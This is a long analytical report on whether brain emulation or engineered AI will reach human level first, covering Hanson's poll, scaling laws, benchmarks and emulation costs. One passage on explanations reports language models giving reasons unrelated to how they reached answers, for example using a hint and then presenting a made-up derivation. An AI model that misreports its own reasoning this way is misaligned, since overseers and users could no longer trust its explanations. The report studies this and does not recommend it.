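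The shortage is worst for recordings of living brains. Microscopes can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second. Recording all 70 million at 200 times a second would require 700 times that data rate, and recording a human brain at the same speed would require about 860,000 times. Scientists can store preserved tissue for years before imaging it, but they have to record a brain's activity while it is alive and working. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect connectomes of large brains to arrive long before comparable recordings. Emulating a mammal would then depend on inferring activity from structure, which they call "an unsolved challenge".

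Their verdict would support the engineering view if researchers knew what data to collect as well as how to collect it. But they can't write a complete list until somebody finds out which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons could arrive within three to eight years, for about $100 million. Building one would test the engineering view much better than another forecast about humans would. He expects early human emulations to be generic, built from many people's data, so they would reach Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 at best and would not preserve anyone's memories.

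Neuroscientists as a group are more doubtful. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in its connection patterns and synapse strengths, but they reached no consensus on which physical features are essential. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure could in theory be enough to create an emulation.

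The survey also asked when emulation would be achieved, and the median answers were around 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Most respondents don't work on emulation, and their guesses deserve no more trust than AI researchers' guesses about AI. Still, the respondents know how hard it is to get a circuit model to work, and their median date for the worm is about when Schons expects the first human emulation.

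## 2020 to 2026: whether deep learning's success has refuted the argument

If AI had kept advancing at the average rate that respondents to Hanson's poll reported, by 2026 it would have covered 8.5% of the distance to human ability in analogical reasoning, a third in language, and less than 2% in robotic grasping. It has gone much further in at least the first two, which is a serious problem for the slow-progress premise. How this affects the breakthrough premise depends on how much of the gain came from new ideas.

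### Regrading the poll

In a 2022 comment on the LessWrong essay *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, regraded the oldest answers. He thought Hanson's method was crazy and was already producing terrible predictions. He expected researchers who answered the same question again to give much higher percentages.

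| Subfield | Share covered in 20 years, from the poll | Christiano's view in 2022 | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 5% | Letter puzzles almost completely solved | He tried only ten |
| Knowledge representation | 10% | No grade | Unclear what the goal was |
| Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Far more than 5% in the last ten years | No agreed measure |
| Language | 20% | Much more than another 20% in ten years | Long projects are harder than short texts |
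| Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Probably 10% or more in ten years | Real objects are harder than simulated ones |
| Early vision | 5% | Close to human level or past it | The 5% was probably about the science of human vision |

The letter puzzles come from Melanie Mitchell's own research. In a typical one, *abc* becomes *abd*, and the solver has to work out what *ijk* should become. Christiano gave ten of them to an OpenAI language model, which got nine right. The puzzles were hard for the programs of the 1990s because they had to discover each pattern from a few basic concepts. A language model has seen the alphabet in a vast amount of text, so its success may be weaker evidence about analogy in general.

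ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began, is a better check because its puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in small games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, recorded a best AI score of about 0.5% in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with added software that managed the model's working notes. The gap between these two scores makes it hard to tell how much of the ability is the model's own, but both are far higher than one would expect from a field at 8.5% of human level.

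Christiano did not grade Hanson's own area, probability. The nearest current evidence comes from forecasting. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. The remaining challenges include conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The paper Hanson presented in 2012 was about markets for betting on combinations of events, which are one way of answering such questions. Forecasting the news is only loosely related to the mathematics his colleagues worked on, so these results are a weak basis for a new percentage.

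### Grasping, explanation and the video demonstration

Robotic grasping is the hardest case to regrade. Christiano admitted that he had no good way to measure it, and thought robots might be near human level in simulation. A simulator has data on the weight, shape and friction of every object, whereas a real hand has to find a wet glass in a crowded sink and adjust its grip as the glass slips. Language models don't learn this from text. If Christiano was right that grasping had covered at least 10% of the distance to human ability in ten years, progress had become at least twenty times faster since Aaron Dollar's answer in 2014, but robots could still be far from human level.

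Thore Husfeldt's answer about explanations that people can understand, under 0.5%, may have held up the worst. A language model can explain a tax rule to a ten-year-old and try a different comparison if the child is still confused. But Husfeldt may have meant programs that explain their own decisions, where progress is less certain. Experimenters have found language models giving reasons that had little to do with how they reached an answer. For example, a model may take the answer from a hint in the question and then present a derivation as if it had used one. People do something similar, but an engineer who needs to know why a program refused a loan can't rely on an explanation that is only plausible.

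The video program that impressed Hanson in 2012 wrote a true sentence only about a quarter of the time. Commercial models now accept long videos and answer follow-up questions about them, a much harder task than writing one sentence about a simple clip. To measure the improvement, someone would have to show the old clips to a current model and have people judge its sentences by the same rules.

### What went wrong with the forecast

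The respondents may have described the past accurately, but the forecast wrongly assumed that progress would continue at the same average speed. Several of them had already noticed an acceleration, and their fields kept accelerating.

Hanson also expected each subfield to need its own tools. A single language model now translates, writes programs, solves analogies and explains things, so progress in one area came with progress in many others. In a 2008 debate with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that AI would learn to use Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand in formal logic, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing instead. Zack Davis, another commenter under Jotto999's essay, thinks language models clearly falsify this prediction and probably count against Hanson's view that it was "pure fantasy"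 to get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data to the right mathematical architecture.

Davis also cautions that it is easy to decide in hindsight whose general outlook fits events better, which is not the same as checking a record of precise forecasts. The poll is less open to this problem than most old arguments because it contains numbers and Hanson stated how he extrapolated from them. But nobody defined the units, so the regrading is imprecise too.

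### The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning

A supporter of the breakthrough premise could accept all of this and still say that AI advanced because somebody had an important idea. The best candidate is the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use.

A language model splits text into words or parts of words and learns to predict the next one. Earlier networks read a sentence in order and carried forward a running summary, so details from the beginning tended to fade. They were also slow to train, because each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer lets every word draw directly on the others. For each word *i* it calculates three lists of numbers, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then builds a new description of the word as a weighted sum:

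new description of word *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*).

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the weights for each word add up to 1. In "Maria phoned the plumber because her boiler had failed", a trained network may give "Maria" a large weight when it processes "her". The network learns the numbers used to compute the queries, keys and values by predicting text, without anyone writing a rule for this. Transformers can process all the words of a training passage at once, so they make good use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

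In 2020 OpenAI researchers showed how predictably such models improve with size. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls roughly as a power of the computing used to train it:

*L* = *A* × *C*⁻ᵇ.

With *b* at about 0.05, an early estimate for language models, ten times more computing cuts the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times more cuts it by about 29%. Models that predict text only slightly better have often gained useful skills. Engineers can train a few small models, draw the curve, and estimate the loss of a model a thousand times more expensive before they buy the chips. This predictability is very close to what supporters of emulation said only emulation could offer.

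A newer method trains models to reason. The model writes many long attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers, for instance by running the model's code. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, an old technique, applied to a model that has already learned a great deal from text. It works best where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and is harder to apply to tasks such as planning a business or maintaining a friendship.

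### Dividing the credit

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the contribution of better methods. An earlier estimate was that better methods had cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models, one by one, to see how much each had helped. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature still left the total under a hundredfold.

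They then compared transformers with an older kind of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. When they extrapolated this trend to large models, the gain they could explain rose to 6,930-fold, most of it from the change to the transformer.

An idea can become more valuable with scale. Suppose one method's loss falls as *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵ and a better one's as *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶, where *C* is the amount of computing, and the two losses are equal at one unit. To match the better method at *C* units, the worse one needs *C*¹·² units, which is *C*⁰·² times as much. Without any further improvement, the better method therefore saves a factor of 10 at 100,000 units and a factor of 100 at ten billion.

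So credit can't be divided between insight and scale in fixed shares. Most of the measured gain in efficiency depends on one invention, but that invention would have helped far less without much larger computers. By common estimates, the largest training runs grew by a factor of tens of millions over the same years, far more than even the 22,000-fold gain estimated for better methods. In 2022 a commenter on Jotto999's essay, apparently Christiano, wrote that performance was "dominated by scale and engineering rather than clever ideas".

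In deep learning, as in brain scanning, a few inventions that nobody had scheduled made it worthwhile to spend heavily on known methods. The claim that engineered AI had no similar path forward was reasonable in 2012 but wrong by about 2020.

### Current evidence on the slow-progress premise

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This "time horizon" was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That is about eight doublings in three years. METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

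The time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon about 20 times higher for software engineering work that is easy to check than for METR's own tasks. A model with a horizon of 10 hours on METR's tasks could often complete a job of 200 hours, or five working weeks, provided a program could check whether the job was done. The horizon seems to be shorter than METR's for randomly chosen work inside AI companies. We would expect this pattern if much of the recent progress came from training on problems with checkable answers.

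It is also unclear how long the time horizon has to become. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, try to forecast when an AI will be so good at programming that a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. They say nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would correspond to it. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, and extrapolate the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast today and the excess of 0.5 doubles every year, they will work twice as fast next year, three times as fast the year after, and five times as fast the year after that.

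Results on whole jobs are weaker. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* cited findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That figure may have been out of date by July, when Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #175* reported that scores on an index of remote work had risen sharply with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) questions the use of benchmarks to predict automation. Its example is OpenAI's GDPval, for which hundreds of experts built realistic work tasks at great expense. Even these tasks leave out much of a job. For example, a test may ask for a finished report, but an employee also has to find out whether the client wants something else.

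These limits affect forecasts of when AI will replace people, but they don't justify a rate of 5% every twenty years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were also too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Expecting what those leaders promised within six months to take between six and 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

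Eighteen months is a short period, and Todd includes his own forecasts among those he judges. But his comparison agrees with the regraded poll. The slow-progress premise has been wrong about how fast AI gains abilities that people can test. It could still prove right about robotics, or about some ability that present tests miss.

### Whether an idea is still missing

The breakthrough premise has lasted better, though in a weaker form. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on image recognition that helped start the deep learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In a November 2025 interview, he divided the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and said he expected another age of research to follow. He thought that making models another hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what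 they can do. He was puzzled that models do so much better on tests than in practical use, and suspected that they generalise poorly from what they have learned.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine needs a model of how the physical world behaves, which it can use to plan. The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks have to be combined with explicit symbols and rules before they can reason reliably. These critics disagree about what is missing, so they can't all have identified the main gap, if there is one. AI developers don't have an agreed list of remaining problems either.

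The amount of computing that reinforcement learning requires gives some support to Sutskever. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing to train a model to predict text and one unit for reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. Once the developer uses 100 units for each, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Gains that took little extra computing at first therefore come to require a lot. Sutskever had heard from people on Twitter that companies were already using more computing for reinforcement learning than for predicting text.

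The next year's results did not suggest that progress had simply run out. Todd wrote in October 2026 that all four sources of progress he counts were still working: training on text, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and software that lets them act on their own. The contents of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* are more mixed. They include a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and signs that AI has started to help build itself, but also AI's continuing difficulty in running a business and "four reasons long timelines are still possible".

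The forecasts remain very wide. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines general AI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In June 2026 he gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His forecast is even more spread out than one for the single unpredictable discovery in the toy calculation near the start of the report. If that discovery had the same chance of coming every year, and an even chance of coming by the end of 2034, it would have a 25% chance of coming by about the end of 2029 and a 75% chance by about 2043.

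Alexander gives reasons to expect either faster or slower progress. AI could speed up its own development, or it could turn out to lack something that notes and workarounds can't replace, such as the ability to keep learning from experience. A shortage of computing power around 2028 might also slow progress. The spread therefore comes mostly from doubt about whether the present trend will continue. That is different from having no trend, but it is little more help to someone who wants a date.

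Specialists looking at the same evidence also disagree. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI that could sustain itself without people, a later milestone than human-level ability. Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee, whose objections to emulation Hanson answered in 2016, thinks it could plausibly arrive in 20 years at the earliest.

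The strict breakthrough premise was that nobody could name a path from existing AI to human-level AI. Many engineers can now name one, and they have gone a long way along it. Nobody knows whether it goes all the way, so a supporter of the argument can still reasonably say that it is hard to predict when human-level AI will arrive. As the toy calculations showed, this uncertainty is no reason to expect emulation to arrive first.

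### Hanson's defence

In 1983 Hanson, then a 25-year-old physics student, read about impressive new AI demonstrations, concluded that machines would soon outthink people, and left for Silicon Valley to work on AI. He was "quite wrong", he wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a contribution to a magazine's survey of experts. The piece is undated but probably comes from 2022 or 2023, because he treated the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the latest news. He said that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He thinks people misjudge how far AI still has to go because their own minds feel simple to them and most of the complexity is hidden from them.

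He preferred to look at spending. The world economy pays far more for human workers than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. He thought the time to worry would be when AI's share of that spending was high, and said it had long been very low and was rising very slowly. His median date for human-level AI was about 2150. He was fairly sure it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it.

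Pay is a sensible measure because employers have usually checked that the work they pay for is useful, while a company that publishes a test score may have trained its model for the test. But a low share of pay is weak evidence of how much time remains if that share is growing exponentially. If AI earned 0.1% of what the world pays for work, and its share doubled every year, it would earn only about 3% after five years but about half after nine.

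Hanson's claim therefore depends on the slow rise, and later events have weakened that part. *My AI Opinions* notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal computer companies at the same stage. The first item in 80,000 Hours' list of evidence is that AI revenue "explodes". OpenAI's sales also passed the $1 billion threshold in Hanson's bet about GPT models before the 2025 deadline.

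He has stronger support on the wider economy. A 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about economic growth. According to the investment newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?*, they expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth if it improves at a moderate pace. Even if it improves rapidly, only the people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI's effects will resemble those of earlier technologies unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. His team studies what matters besides ability when AI is put to real use.

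This evidence is about how quickly businesses and governments will change, and may have little to do with when AI becomes capable. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander treats the two separately and gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do most knowledge work and AI that actually does half of it. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread in the same way. If he is right, Hanson's measure could stay low for years after engineered AI had reached human level, and would be a poor guide to which technology got there first.

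### What Hanson says now

In the same contribution, Hanson guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. He was comparing emulation with only one kind of engineered AI, so his guess doesn't imply that emulation had more than an even chance of being first. It was still surprising, because by then language models were improving every few months and nobody had emulated a worm.

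His estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have varied. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. The topics listed for his undated interview with The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, include full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and a pause in innovation lasting several centuries. They also include his view that chess and routine benchmarks are poor predictors of how AI will perform in the economy, and his observation that automation has grown steadily while computing power has grown exponentially. That observation is a fair reply to anyone who predicts automation directly from a graph of computing power, though it has less force against predictions based on a graph of tasks completed.

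In a 2026 interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Robin Hanson looked back at *The Age of Em* ten years after its publication. He said it was "not crazy" to think that emulation would be the first human-level AI, and that he still saw a substantial chance of it. He also argued that the book would be worth writing even at much lower odds. If the future deserves a hundred books, he said, then a future with a 1% chance deserves one, and he thought the age of em met that standard. But he now feared, and maybe even expected, that it would come later than he had hoped.

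A 1% chance is a good reason to have written the book, but the original argument remains viable only if the chance is substantial. Hanson apparently hasn't announced a shorter forecast for engineered AI either. When a reader of his blog suggested in 2026 that he had changed his mind about how far away it was, someone, probably Hanson, replied that he had said nothing about timescales.

### How the two projects changed places

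Critics now turn the original argument around, saying that engineered AI has become a matter of scaling up methods that work, while emulation waits for discoveries. The tests for engineering at the beginning of this report mostly support them. Engineered AI has a method that works at smaller scales, and developers can estimate a larger model's cost and how well it will predict text. The same is true of scanning brains for emulation. But even for the worm, nobody has a component model that turns a complete scan into a simulated animal that behaves and learns normally, so emulation as a whole has no working method to scale up.

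The reversal isn't complete, because each project's plan has a different gap. Emulation researchers can describe the finished product exactly, since it has to behave as a particular brain would, but they don't know which biological details it needs. AI developers know how to make the next model better, but they can't say what loss or time horizon amounts to human-level ability. A supporter could fairly claim that emulation still has the clearer goal, which was a large part of its appeal in 2008, but a clear goal doesn't make the missing measurements easier to obtain.

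djbinder's 2026 memo on LessWrong reaches a firmer conclusion about the order. It puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, with general AI probably within five to ten years, so there is almost no overlap between the two forecasts. djbinder adds that the emulation dates are generally for a copy that runs for a few seconds with fixed synapses. A copy that could learn would take longer.

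The memo also considers what would happen if general AI arrived tomorrow and researchers used it to build an emulation. Software could take over the tracing, the proofreading and the design of experiments. The laboratory work would still take time:

| Step | Time with advanced AI | Why it can't go much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules for neurons | 3–12 months | Each batch of cultured neurons needs 1–3 months to mature |
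| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each attempt means preparing, scanning and emulating a whole brain |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemicals need weeks to soak in, and thousands of microscopes have to work in parallel |

The steps mostly have to be done in sequence, so together they take between 7 and 20 months, assuming very little goes wrong. The scan destroys the brain, so a team that later discovered it had failed to label an important molecule would have to start again with another brain. djbinder expects the gap to be several years.

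Even then, an emulation might not be worth running. djbinder estimates that one would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It could run at up to about five times human speed, so the work a human does in an hour would cost at least $4,000 to $16,000. That price would have to fall at least a hundredfold to make Hanson's economy of cheap copied workers possible. Cheaper chips would help, but they would also make engineered AI cheaper, and djbinder expects engineered AI to continue to cost far less than emulation.

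These requirements depend on how much detail a brain model needs. The forecast that engineered AI will come first depends less on the level of detail, because even the least demanding emulation can't be built until a brain has been scanned.

The order also reflects where the money went. djbinder accepts that emulation would arrive noticeably sooner with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies now spend on AI, but thinks that much funding is unlikely before general AI exists. A half-finished language model can answer customers' questions or write code, so each generation has helped pay for the next. Tyler pointed out that an unfinished emulation has no such uses to attract funding.
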